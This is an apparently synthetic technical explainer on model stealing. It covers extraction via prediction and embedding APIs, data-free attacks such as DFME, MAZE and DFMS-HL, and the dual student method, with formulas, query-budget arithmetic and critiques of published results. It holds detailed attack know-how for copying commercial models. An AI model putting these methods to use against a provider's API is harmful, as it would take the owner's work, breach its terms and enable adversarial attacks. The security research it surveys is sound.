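# Data-Free Model Stealing with Dual Student Networks and the Defence of Embedding APIs

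## Model stealing and what an embedding API gives away

Model stealing is the copying of a machine-learning model by someone who can use it but cannot see inside it. Much of the literature prefers the name model extraction. Companies that sell access to a model usually keep it on their own servers and offer an API, an interface through which a customer's program sends an input and receives an output. The customer never gets the model's parameters, the numbers that training has set and that determine what the model computes. But every input paired with its output is an example of the model's behaviour, and someone who collects enough pairs can train a second model on them. The model behind the API is the target model, and the attacker's own model is the student. (Papers also write "victim" or "teacher" for the target.)

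Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, turned this into a practical attack on paid prediction services. Their simplest case needs no training at all. A logistic regression takes an input x of d numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant β, and converts the sum into a confidence p between 0 and 1. Undoing that conversion gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

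which is a linear equation in the d unknown weights w and the unknown β. So d + 1 queries give d + 1 equations, and solving them recovers the model. A digit-recognition model hosted by Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and the copy matched the original on every input tested. (The targets were stand-ins that the researchers had trained in their own accounts.) Hiding the confidence values and returning only the predicted class did not stop the attacks, though for some types of model they then needed up to 100 times as many queries.

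Attackers usually steal a deep network by training a student model, because a network with millions of parameters does not in practice reduce to equations that anyone can solve this way.

### Training on someone else's answers

Suppose the target sorts photographs into cats, foxes and dogs, and the attacker sends it a picture. The last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Say the logits are 2 for cat, 1 for fox and −1 for dog. A function called the softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

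pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here that comes to 70.5% cat, 26% fox and 3.5% dog. The full list of probabilities is called a soft label, and the single word "cat" is called a hard label.

The attacker now feeds the same picture to the student, which outputs, say, 50% cat, 30% fox and 20% dog. A loss is a number that measures how far the student's output is from the desired one. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, where p is the target's list and q the student's. In this example it is 0.86, and its minimum, reached when the two lists match, is 0.71. The gradient of the loss gives, for each of the student's parameters, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The training program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with more pictures, many thousands of times. All of this happens on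 the attacker's machine, using only the target's outputs.

Soft labels train a student model better than hard labels do. Cho and Hariharan (2019) explain in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* that when several classes get a high probability, the image may well lie near the boundary between them, which the class name alone doesn't show. Training on the hard label "cat" would push the student towards 100% cat, and it wouldn't learn that the image also resembles a fox.

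These techniques were developed for model compression, not theft. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used them to transfer what a large model had learned to a small one that takes less compute to run, and called the process distillation. They also softened the labels by dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities for the cat picture above become about 55%, 33% and 12%, so the less likely classes weigh more in the loss.

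In ordinary distillation, the owner of the large model trains the student. The owner has the original training data and its true labels, can read the logits and hidden layers, and can run the model as often as they like. An attacker has only what the API returns, usually pays for each query, and has to find their own inputs. The attacker may also need a different loss. Distillation often adds a term that rewards the student for predicting the true label, but Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, left that term out when they copied models with borrowed pictures, because a borrowed picture may show none of the target's classes.

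### What an embedding API sells

An encoder turns an input into an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, rather than assigning it to a class. Inputs with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing text and code embeddings*, the vector for "canine companions say" is closer to the vector for "woof" than to the one for "meow". The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

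Most buyers of embeddings are developers. To build a search engine, a developer sends every document to the API once and stores the vectors in a database. When a user types a query, the program embeds the query and returns the documents whose vectors are nearest to it. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* guide also lists clustering, recommendation, anomaly detection and classification as uses. Each of these is a downstream task, which the customer carries out using the vectors the provider sells.

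On its product page, OpenAI describes *text-embedding-3-large* as its most capable embedding model. It costs $0.13 per million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so a dollar covers roughly 9,600 pages of text. Each request returns 3,072 numbers unless the customer asks for fewer. Google's current model, gemini-embedding-2, also returns 3,072 numbers by default. According to Google's *Embeddings* guide, it places text, images, video, audio and documents in one shared space, so users can search for a picture with a written query. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Choi and Duerig, 2026) announced the model in March 2026 for uses such as semantic search and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant documents and gives them to a language model before it answers.

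An attacker can use the embeddings an API returns to train a copy of the model, called the student. A ten-class classifier returns at most ten probabilities, while one call to an embedding API can return thousands of numbers, so an embedding generally reveals more than a label does. The student's training hardly changes, except that the loss measures the distance between two embedding vectors instead of two lists of probabilities.

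### A good copy and a faithful copy

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two measures of how well a student copies its target. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the student gives the true answer, and fidelity is the share on which it gives the target's answer. The two differ when the target makes mistakes. If the target labels a picture of a fox "cat", for example, the student must answer "fox" to be accurate but "cat" to be faithful to the target. Perfect fidelity on every possible input is called functional equivalence. Nobody can get a closer copy through queries alone, because different sets of parameters can compute the same function. In a common type of network, for instance, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving those coming out doesn't change any output.

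Fidelity is the harder of the two, partly because of chance. Jagielski and colleagues trained ten students on the same data, a set of small clothing pictures called Fashion-MNIST, and varied only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. The students agreed on about 93.4% of test pictures. With both sources of randomness fixed, agreement rose only to 93.7%, because graphics processors do not repeat a calculation exactly. On inputs of pure noise, the students with nothing fixed agreed only 60.2% of the time.

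Trained copies can exceed 93.4% agreement with their targets, though later work sometimes quotes that figure rather like a general ceiling. In the same paper, a student of a house-number classifier matched its target on 97.6% of test pictures. The pattern that holds more generally is that copies match their targets more often on typical inputs than on strange ones.

An embedding has no true value, so an encoder's accuracy is measured by its performance on a downstream task, such as how often a search finds the right document. Fidelity means that the student's vectors lie close to the target's. It may not matter to a customer who wants a new search engine, but it matters a great deal to someone searching a database that the original encoder has already filled, because the new query vectors have to be comparable with the existing document vectors.

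### Why anyone would bother

The obvious motive for stealing a model is money. Jagielski and colleagues cite a language model of 340 million parameters whose training cost about $61,000 in hardware per run, and they note that searching for a good design often costs more than the final run. A copy can be far cheaper. In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) trained students that came close to the search quality of embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere for under $300. Anyone who uses a student instead of the API also stops paying for each query. Tamber and colleagues add motives that an ordinary customer might share: faster responses, freedom to adapt the model, and no need to send private text to an outside company.

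Reselling the copy threatens the provider more directly, because the thief can charge less than a provider that has to recover its development costs. OpenAI's *Business terms* forbid model extraction, but they have let customers use outputs to train embedding models or classifiers as long as they do not distribute or sell them.

Other attackers want a copy to practise on. Tramèr and colleagues considered spam and fraud filters, where someone with a copy can test messages in private until one gets through. The attacker can also use the student's parameters to compute gradients and design adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model go wrong. Many of these also work on the original, and more of them transfer when the copy has higher fidelity. Tamber and colleagues raise the same possibility for search, where a stolen encoder could help someone write passages that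 rank higher than they deserve. A copy can also help attackers recover the target's training data, and Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, treat extraction as a step towards this and other attacks.

### What the attacker starts with

The attacker needs inputs to send to the target, and the best ones are the target's own training data, even without the labels. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Their attacker had all 50,000 training pictures but asked the target to label only 250 of them, and used the rest unlabelled to learn what such pictures look like. The student reached 88.0% accuracy with 250 queries and 93.3% with 4,000, compared with the target's 95.8%.

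Few outsiders have the training data, so most attacks use a surrogate dataset, which is real data that the attacker collects and sends to the target instead. In another experiment, Jagielski and colleagues attacked a model trained on a billion Instagram pictures that no attacker could obtain. They queried it with the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet, a public collection. The student's top five guesses included the right class 94.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the same network trained on ImageNet's own labels. This small gain came from knowledge the attacker had no other way to get.

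An attacker may also have no data at all, neither the training set nor a substitute. Jagielski and colleagues left this case aside. They expected progress in generating artificial data to help such attackers, but thought a thief would normally have data, since the point of stealing a model is to use it on some.

Truong and colleagues tested how much the choice of surrogate dataset matters. They trained one target model on CIFAR-10 and another on SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits, then tried to copy each using several sets of images. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred different classes, and MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits. Each attack with real images used at most 50,000 distinct ones. The table gives each copy's accuracy on its target's task.

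| Inputs sent as queries | Copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier | Copy of the SVHN classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Target's own accuracy, for comparison | 95.5% | 96.2% |
| The target's training pictures | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | not tried |
| The other target's pictures | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| MNIST | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random noise | 10.0% | 84.1% |

The choice of surrogate dataset matters a great deal for the CIFAR-10 classifier. CIFAR-100 works almost as well as the real training data, house numbers lose almost 30 points, and noise leaves the student at 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. The choice matters much less for the SVHN classifier. Photographs of animals and vehicles copy it almost perfectly, and even noise gets the student to 84.1%. Truong and colleagues suggest that recognising digits is a simpler task, which a student can learn from almost any input, but two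 targets are not many to test that hypothesis on. The 93.5% reached with CIFAR-100 also makes surrogate datasets in general look more effective than they are, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection of pictures, and a real attacker would rarely find a dataset so similar to the secret one.

Still, the CIFAR-10 column is a good reason to study attacks without data. A model is often valuable because its training data are rare, and rare data are the hardest to find a suitable surrogate for. The argument is weaker for a general text encoder. Tamber and colleagues copied two commercial ones using only a public collection of web passages and search queries. An encoder for medical scans or industrial parts might be closer to the CIFAR-10 case, though none of these experiments tested one. For targets like that, Truong and colleagues replaced the dataset with a generator,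 a network that turns random noise into queries, trained to find inputs on which the student and the target still disagree.

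## Data-free stealing with one student

Truong and colleagues called their method data-free model extraction (DFME). *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) describes a very similar attack from the same year. Both groups started from data-free distillation, in which a generator makes up the training inputs because the original data are no longer available. Data-free distillation needs access to the large model's internals, and most of what is new in the two papers is how they work without it. Later methods have beaten both scores, but the dual student method reuses much of the technique behind DFME and MAZE.

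### The game between generator and student

The generator G turns a vector z of random noise into an image x = G(z), and the attacker gets an answer to it from both the target T and the student S. Training changes the student so as to lower the loss L between the two answers, and changes the generator so as to raise it:

min_S max_G E_z [ L( T(G(z)), S(G(z)) ) ]

Here E_z is the average over random draws of z. In this min-max game, the student is trained to minimize the score and the generator to maximize it. The generator's role is to avoid wasted queries. If the student and the target both output "70% cat, 26% fox" for an image, the student has almost nothing to learn from it. An image that the target classifies as a cat and the student classifies as a dog is worth a query.

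The set-up resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to imitate a fixed collection of real pictures. In DFME, however, the generator's goal changes during training, as Truong and colleagues point out. Once the student matches the target on one kind of image, that kind no longer raises the loss, and training pushes the generator towards another. The generated images don't look like photographs. Truong and colleagues saw no similarity between their generator's images and the training pictures, and MAZE's images lack a clear division between foreground and background.

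Each round of DFME has two phases. In the first, the student stays fixed while the generator takes one step. The generator turns 256 noise vectors into 256 images, the target and the student classify them, and the attacker adjusts the generator's parameters slightly in the direction that raises the loss. In the second phase, the generator stays fixed while the student takes five steps. For each step, the generator makes 256 images from new noise, the target classifies them, and the attacker adjusts the student's parameters to bring its outputs closer to the target's. The rounds repeat until the query budget runs out.

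MAZE adds a third phase, experience replay. The attacker saves every image and answer from the student's steps and retrains the student on ten batches of these saved pairs, which requires no further queries. Without replay, the student tends to lose what it learned early, and the generator may return to images it has already used. In tests by Kariyappa and colleagues, replay improved the student's accuracy by 7.3% on average.

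### The missing gradient

The student's step is easy to compute, because the target's answer is just a list of fixed numbers to aim at. The generator's step is harder. Changing the generator changes the image, and changing the image changes the target's answer as well as the student's. By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient of the loss with respect to the generator's parameters θ splits into two factors:

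∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂x · ∂x/∂θ

The attacker owns the generator and can compute ∂x/∂θ exactly. But ∂L/∂x, the rate at which the disagreement changes with each pixel, depends on the target's internal parameters, which the attacker can't see because the API returns only outputs.

Both papers fill the gap with zeroth-order gradient estimation: change the input a little, look at how much the output changes, and infer the slope. The particular formula is known as forward differences:

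estimate of ∂L/∂x = (1/m) Σᵢ d · [ L(x + εuᵢ) − L(x) ] / ε · uᵢ

In this formula, d is the number of values in the image, ε is a small step (0.001 in both papers), and u₁ to u_m are m random directions, each a vector of length 1. The fraction is the slope of the loss along uᵢ. Multiplying it by uᵢ gives a vector that points in a direction in which the loss increases. The factor d is needed because a random direction recovers, on average, only 1/d of the gradient.

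For example, an "image" of two pixels has d = 2. If its loss is 0.500 and the true gradient, which the attacker doesn't know, is (2, 1), then a step of 0.001 along u₁ = (0.6, 0.8) raises the loss to 0.502. The slope is therefore 2, and the estimate is 2 × 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2), which points roughly the right way. A step of the same size along u₂ = (0.8, −0.6) raises the loss to 0.501, which gives 2 × 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (1.6, −1.2). The average of the two estimates is (2, 1), the true gradient. The average is exact because u₁ and u₂ are at right angles and two pixels have only two independent directions.

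A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, so an exact answer would take 3,072 such directions per picture. A generator has millions of parameters, so both methods apply the formula to the image instead of the generator's weights. They estimate only the factor they can't compute, then pass the estimate back through the generator with exact calculations. Truong and colleagues also make their small changes just before the generator's last operation, which squeezes the pixel values into the permitted range, so every altered image stays within what the target accepts.

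In practice the estimates are very rough. DFME uses a single random direction per image, and in 3,072 dimensions such a direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with the true gradient. The estimate is still useful because it has the right sign. If the loss falls along u, the slope is negative and the formula reverses the vector, so for a small enough step the estimate always points in a direction that increases the loss. Truong and colleagues tested the importance of the sign by reversing the estimate at random half the time, and the student never exceeded 20% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Kariyappa and colleagues ran MAZE with the target's true gradient instead of an estimate. This improved the student's accuracy by 3.8% on average with reduced query budgets, but the difference was negligible with 30 million queries.

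### How the queries divide

Every estimate costs queries that do not train the student. For each image in a generator step, the attacker needs the target's answer on the image itself and on m altered copies, which makes m + 1 queries. Each image in a student step needs one. With n_G generator steps and n_S student steps per round, and equal batches, the share of the budget that trains the student is

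r = n_S / ( n_S + (m + 1) n_G )

DFME takes five student steps for each generator step. With one direction, the student's share of the queries is 5 / (5 + 2) = 5/7, or about 71%. With ten directions, it drops to 5/16, or about 31%.

Truong and colleagues recorded how many queries DFME needed to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of directions. The last column below shows their query totals multiplied by r.

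| Directions per image (m) | Share that trains the student | Total queries to reach 85% | Queries that trained the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 10.0 million | 7.2 million |
| 3 | 56% | 10.0 million | 5.6 million |
| 5 | 45% | 16.3 million | 7.4 million |
| 8 | 36% | 13.8 million | 4.9 million |
| 10 | 31% | 20.0 million | 6.3 million |

The totals are noisy, but the last column has no clear trend. The student seems to need roughly 5 to 7.5 million answers however good the gradient estimates are, and most of the queries added by the extra directions are overhead.

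MAZE gave different results. With 20 million queries on CIFAR-10, ten directions worked better than one, five or twenty. On two easier tasks, classifying house numbers and clothing, using fewer directions was always better. The CIFAR-10 results may differ because the two methods use different losses, and MAZE's gives the generator a weaker gradient. No experiment has tested that explanation.

### Choosing the loss

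MAZE measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual choice in distillation:

KL = Σᵢ Tᵢ log( Tᵢ / Sᵢ )

where Tᵢ and Sᵢ are the probabilities that the target and the student give to class i. This is the cross-entropy minus the lowest value the cross-entropy can take, so it is zero when the two lists match. For the photograph that the target called 70.5% cat and the student 50% cat, it comes to 0.858 − 0.714 = 0.144. DFME uses the ℓ1 distance between the logits instead, with tᵢ for the target's and sᵢ for the student's:

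ℓ1 = Σᵢ | tᵢ − sᵢ |

The difference matters when the student is already close. Near a match, KL grows roughly with the square of the mismatch, so when the mismatch shrinks to a tenth, the slope does too. The absolute value in ℓ1 keeps the same slope down to zero. The generator learns from that slope, so under KL its training signal weakens just as the remaining disagreements become hard to find. Truong and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, with an approximate derivation, because a rigorous proof would need further assumptions about the data or about how the student converges. Consistent with the hypothesis, they measured that the gradient at the image shrank much more under KL than under ℓ1 as the student improved. Switching from KL to ℓ1 raised the student's accuracy from 76.7% to 88.1% on CIFAR-10, and from 84.7% to 95.2% on SVHN.

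The ℓ1 loss needs logits, though, and an API normally returns probabilities. Taking the logarithm of a softmax probability gives the logit minus log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), a quantity that is the same for every class but different for every image. DFME removes it by subtracting the mean of the log-probabilities:

recovered zᵢ = log pᵢ − (1/K) Σⱼ log pⱼ

with K the number of classes. What comes out is each logit minus the average logit. For the cat picture, with logits 2, 1 and −1, the recovered values are 1.33, 0.33 and −1.67. All three are too low by 0.67, the average of the true ones. So the trick is only accurate for networks whose logits average close to zero, and Truong and colleagues found that this held for three common designs, where the average error was about 0.00002 or less. Using the plain log-probabilities gave errors of about 4 to 5 and cut the student's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 73.2%.

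### Results, and a failed replication

DFME's student reached 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 million queries and 89.9% with another 10 million, against the target's 95.5%. On SVHN, it reached 95.2% with only 2 million queries, one point below the target, but this is less impressive because pure noise had already copied that classifier fairly well. Noise had failed on CIFAR-10, so the student's result there is due almost entirely to the generator. Even so, 20 million queries is 400 times the number of CIFAR-100 images that had produced a better copy.

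The query counts are also too low. Truong and colleagues say that theirs leave out the queries used to tune the attack, and that accuracy may be sensitive to the settings. Some published accuracies also overstate what an attacker could achieve. In *ZOPGA-KD*, Mukherjee, Pulikunnel and colleagues (2026) tested their student on real pictures after every pass through the training images and reported the best score, which they describe as standard practice. An attacker with no data couldn't choose the best version this way, because they would have no real pictures to test on. On the other hand, someone attacking a model that runs on their own phone or computer may pay nothing for queries, and Truong and colleagues regard such models as more exposed than paid APIs.

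MAZE's reported results were at least as good as DFME's. Kariyappa and colleagues reported 89.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 30 million queries, against a target that scored 92.26%, and between 90% and 99% of the target's accuracy on all four tasks. Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce the CIFAR-10 result from the paper's description and got 45.6% at best. They add in a footnote that the MAZE team declined to share its code. A revised version of *MAZE*, dated October 2022, links to public code and still reports 89.85%.

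The two numbers come from different experiments. The replication used 20 million queries and a different target network, and in MAZE's own tests CIFAR-10 needed the full 30 million to reach 90% of the target's accuracy. That explains part of the gap of more than 40 points, but hardly all of it. The replication by Truong and colleagues reached 91.1% on SVHN with 2 million queries, so it evidently worked, at least on the easier task. A detail missing from the original description, or a high sensitivity to settings, could explain why it did so much worse on CIFAR-10. The 45.6% is a poor summary of MAZE, although later comparisons have listed it as the method's score.

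A less disputed part of *MAZE* concerns attackers who have a little data. Given 100 random examples from the target's training set, Kariyappa and colleagues added a term to the generator's loss that favours images resembling them. The student then reached at least 97% of the target's accuracy on all four tasks and needed 2 to 24 times fewer queries to reach 90%. For many targets, an attacker could plausibly find 100 images.

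Researchers moved away from forward differences mainly because the technique needs so many queries. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) says it makes attacks costly and impractical. Many later methods train the generator through the student instead. Mukherjee and colleagues still used zeroth-order estimates in 2026, but without a generator. They altered noise images directly until the target assigned them to a chosen class with high confidence. Their student reached 87.97% on CIFAR-10 with about 44 million queries, which matches DFME's accuracy but takes twice as many queries.

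### Hard labels and drawn shapes

Forward differences stop working when an API returns only hard labels. A step of 0.001 almost never changes the label from "cat" to "fox", so the measured slope is zero nearly everywhere. Kariyappa and colleagues therefore named hard labels as a natural defence against MAZE, since they would make the attack harder, though not necessarily impossible.

Two years later, *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) overcame this obstacle with DFMS-HL. An earlier hard-label attack had used about 4 billion queries to reach 59.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a target model with about 80% accuracy. DFMS-HL reached 67.0% against a similar target with 8 million queries. Against a stronger target with 95.6% accuracy, its student reached 84.5%, not far below DFME's 88.1%, even though DFME had full probabilities and 20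 million queries.

DFMS-HL manages this by giving up the search for disagreement. Its generator has a loss with two parts, and neither involves the target. One part comes from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the generator's images apart from a pool of reference images; the generator's loss falls when the discriminator can't. The other part spreads the images over the classes. The program averages the student's probabilities over a batch, which gives a share αⱼ for each class j, and computes

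Σⱼ αⱼ log αⱼ

The diversity term is −2.30, its minimum, when the ten classes are equally common, and 0 when every image falls into a single class. The attacker owns the student and the discriminator, so every gradient is exact and nearly every query goes into training the student. Sanyal and colleagues describe the student's gradients as a proxy for the target's. They serve a fairly modest purpose, steering the generator towards classes it produces too rarely, but the diversity term still added about 6 points.

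A soft-label version of the method reached 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ1 loss and 88.4% with KL. This gap of about 3 points is much smaller than the 11-point gap between the same losses in DFME. Only the student trains on this loss here, while in DFME the generator does too, so the smaller gap is consistent with the idea that KL mainly hurts the generator. The comparison is only weak evidence, because the two methods differ in many other ways.

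Researchers disagree about which reference pools an attack can use and still be called data-free. Sanyal and colleagues tried real photographs unrelated to the target's classes, but for the results they call data-free they used 50,000 computer-drawn images of random triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles on plain backgrounds. Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, object that such a dataset "breaks the truly data-free setting". *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) defines data-free attacks as those with no access to any real data, which would allow the computer-drawn shapes.

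DFMS-HL is data-free in the sense that it needs no training data or surrogate dataset, because its shapes are drawn rather than collected. But the method depends on those shapes resembling photographs, in that both have objects with edges in front of a background. When Sanyal and colleagues switched off the discriminator's training, accuracy against the weaker target fell from 67.0% to 57.1%. The choice of shapes matters even more. In one test, large shapes alone gave 80.3%, small shapes alone 56.3%, and a mixture 85.9%. An attacker without real pictures to test on would have trouble knowing which to pick.

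On CIFAR-10, the drawn shapes did about as well as a pool of real house-number images, which gave 84.8%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the shapes gave only 43.6%, compared with 72.8% for a pool of CIFAR-10 photographs and 78.5% for the target itself. Drawn shapes therefore seem to be a reasonable substitute for real pictures only on easier tasks. An attacker would need a different method for inputs that aren't images, and these experiments don't test one.

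Dropping the disagreement game also had a disadvantage for DFMS-HL, since nothing in its generator's loss now favours images that the student gets wrong. It couldn't have kept the game and replaced the target with the student to get a usable gradient, because the loss would then compare the student with itself and always be zero.

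## How the dual student method works

A second student solves this problem. Beetham and colleagues train two copies of the target and train the generator to produce images on which the copies disagree. The loss compares two different networks, so it is usually above zero. The attacker owns both copies, so it can compute the gradient exactly and train the generator without querying the target. Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues published almost the same idea that year in *DisGUIDE* (2023), which explains some details that Beetham and colleagues leave out.

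### The objective and the algorithm

With two students S₁ and S₂, the ideal version of the earlier game would be

min_{S₁,S₂} max_G ‖S₁(x) − T(x)‖ + ‖S₂(x) − T(x)‖,  with x = G(z)

The double bars stand for the distance between two lists of outputs, here the ℓ1 distance. The generator's half of this game still needs the gradient through the target T, which the attacker doesn't have. Beetham and colleagues therefore leave the students' goal alone and give the generator a different one:

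max_G ‖S₁(G(z)) − S₂(G(z))‖

Each student still learns only to match the target, and its loss does not involve the other student. A round of the attack goes as follows.

1. The generator turns random noise into a batch of images, and both students classify them.
2. The attacker measures the distance between the students' answers and adjusts the generator's parameters to increase it.
3. With the generator fixed, the attacker makes a new batch from new noise and sends it to the target.
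4. The attacker adjusts each student separately to bring its answers closer to the target's. Both students get the same images and the same answers.
5. The attacker repeats steps 3 and 4 until the students have taken five steps, then starts the next round.

The pseudocode in Beetham and colleagues' paper has sign errors. It defines the generator's loss as minus the distance between the students, then adds the gradient of that loss to the generator's parameters, which would make the students agree more. It also adds the gradient of each student's error to that student's parameters, which would increase the error. The comments beside those lines and the text of the paper describe the opposite. Changing the plus sign to a minus in each update fixes the problem.

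The pseudocode returns only the first student, but Beetham and colleagues average the outputs of both students in their accuracy experiments. For adversarial examples, they use whichever student is more accurate, which they can only determine by testing on real images.

Only step 3 uses queries. DFME has the same schedule, but its generator steps need queries too, so a dual student round uses 5/7 as many, or about 71%. With 20 million queries, the dual students would train on 20 million answers and DFME's student on about 14.3 million. However, the attacker has to train two networks at every student step, which takes more computing.

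The number of student steps per generator step affects accuracy. Beetham and colleagues got about 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with four, five or six student steps, but only 67% with one and 76% with ten. Rosenthal and colleagues get good copies with one new batch of queries per generator step, but they also retrain the students on three batches of saved answers, so their students take four steps per generator step too. The number of student updates may matter more than the number of new queries, though neither paper tests this.

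### What a disagreement proves

The generator's new goal makes sense because of the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For any class i, with tᵢ for the target's output and aᵢ and bᵢ for the students' outputs,

aᵢ − bᵢ = (aᵢ − tᵢ) + (tᵢ − bᵢ)

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. Adding up over the classes gives

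‖S₁(x) − S₂(x)‖ ≤ ‖S₁(x) − T(x)‖ + ‖S₂(x) − T(x)‖

The left side of the inequality is the students' disagreement, which the attacker can compute without a query. The right side is their total error. If the disagreement is D, the two errors must add up to at least D, so at least one student is wrong by D/2 or more.

Suppose the target gives an image 70% cat, 20% fox and 10% dog. The first student gives 50%, 40% and 10%, and the second gives 80%, 10% and 10%. Their disagreement is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.6. From this alone, the attacker knows before paying for the query that at least one student's error is at least 0.3, half the disagreement. Here the first student's error is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 and the second's is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

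### Errors that both students make

Now suppose both students output 10% cat, 80% fox and 10% dog. Each is wrong by 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, far more than before. But their disagreement is zero, so training does not push the generator to make this image.

With the ℓ1 distance, it is possible to work out exactly how much the generator misses:

total error = disagreement + 2 Σᵢ hᵢ

Here hᵢ is how far the target's value for class i lies outside the range between the two students' values, or zero if it lies inside. In the first example, the target's value is between the students' values for every class, so the disagreement accounts for the whole error of 0.6. In the second, h is 0.6 for both cat and fox, and the disagreement accounts for none of the total error of 2.4.

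Beetham and colleagues correctly describe the disagreement as a lower bound on the quantity they want to maximize, but raising it doesn't "ensure", as they claim, that one of the students is getting farther from the target. Suppose the generator starts from the image on which both students predict 10%, 80% and 10%, and finds another that the target classifies the same way. Only the second student's prediction changes, to 30%, 60% and 10%. The disagreement rises from 0 to 0.4, but the second student's error falls from 1.2 to 0.8, while the first student's stays at 1.2. Raising a lower bound guarantees more error only once the bound exceeds the original error.

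A loss of zero on every possible image would therefore mean a perfect copy in the game with one student, but with two students it would mean only that they are copies of each other. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the two students could in theory agree completely on wrong answers. They didn't see this in their experiments, and they suggest training again from a new random start if it happens.

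The students' training limits the damage because each student learns from the target's answer on every image in a batch, including images on which the students agreed. A shared error therefore gets corrected once the generator happens to produce an image that exposes it. Errors are likely to survive on kinds of images that the generator rarely makes. DisGUIDE reduces this risk by adding DFMS-HL's class-diversity term, which doesn't depend on disagreement, to the generator's loss. The dual student method has no such term, and Beetham and colleagues found that some classes were hard for the generator to produce in run after run. But a diversity term wouldn't help with unusual images of a common class.

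### What keeps the students apart

The method needs students that differ. If they started with the same weights and saw the same batches in the same order, they would take the same steps, and the generator would get almost no signal. Nothing in either student's loss pushes them apart, and Beetham and colleagues don't say how they initialize the students, except in an experiment where they use the method to improve a student already trained by DFMS-HL. There the second student starts untrained, so the two are very different at first.

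Rosenthal and colleagues say more explicitly that they give their two models different random starting weights, which is the only deliberate difference between them. Rounding differences in the software and hardware add a little more variation.

Different starting weights are probably enough to make the two students disagree, judging by experiments on ordinary training. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on the same pictures, in the same order, from different starting weights. The share of test pictures on which the two networks disagreed was close to the share that each got wrong, although the researchers had expected them to agree on nearly everything. The error rate was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Many of these networks were ResNet-18s, the general design that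 Beetham and colleagues use for their students.

The same figures imply that the networks share many errors. Suppose each network gets 100 of 1,000 pictures wrong and the two disagree on 80, so that the error rate is 1.25 times the disagreement rate. If they give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong, each is wrong alone on 40 pictures and both are wrong on 60. A search for disagreement would find the 80 pictures that exactly one network gets wrong and miss the 60 that both get wrong.

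That example uses real photographs and true labels. Generated images may behave differently, especially since the generator is trained to produce images on which the students disagree. Such images should also become harder to find during training, because both students learn to match the same target outputs and the differences left by their random initialisation should shrink as the copies improve. This is fine if the students are converging on the target, but the attacker can check that only on generated images.

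### Query by committee

Choosing queries by disagreement between students is an old idea in active learning, where the learner picks the examples to be labelled. In the early 1990s, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed in *Query by Committee* that several students be trained on the same data and the next query be an input on which their predictions are evenly split.

A guessing game illustrates query by committee. The target is a secret number between 0 and 1, and each query reveals whether the queried number is above or below it. Suppose earlier answers have narrowed the secret down to between 0.4 and 0.6. A random query has only a 20% chance of landing in that interval, and its answer is useless if it lands outside. A committee of two picks two random guesses inside the interval and queries a number between them, so every answer narrows the interval. With random queries, the average error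 falls roughly in proportion to 1 over the number of queries, while with a committee it falls exponentially. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992), in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, proved that two members are enough for this exponential decrease, provided the average information gained per query stays above some positive level.

This theory also gives a better reason than the triangle inequality for trusting disagreement. In the setting that Seung and colleagues study, the committee members are random draws from all the students consistent with the answers so far, and before the next answer arrives the target is equally likely to be any of those students. If a share p of them would answer yes to a yes-or-no question, two random members disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). A member disagrees with the target with the same probability, because the target is in effect another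 random draw. So on average the disagreement at each input equals the error there, and a generator that maximizes one also maximizes the other. Both members are wrong together with probability p(1 − p), so even an ideal committee of two misses half of each member's errors in any single comparison.

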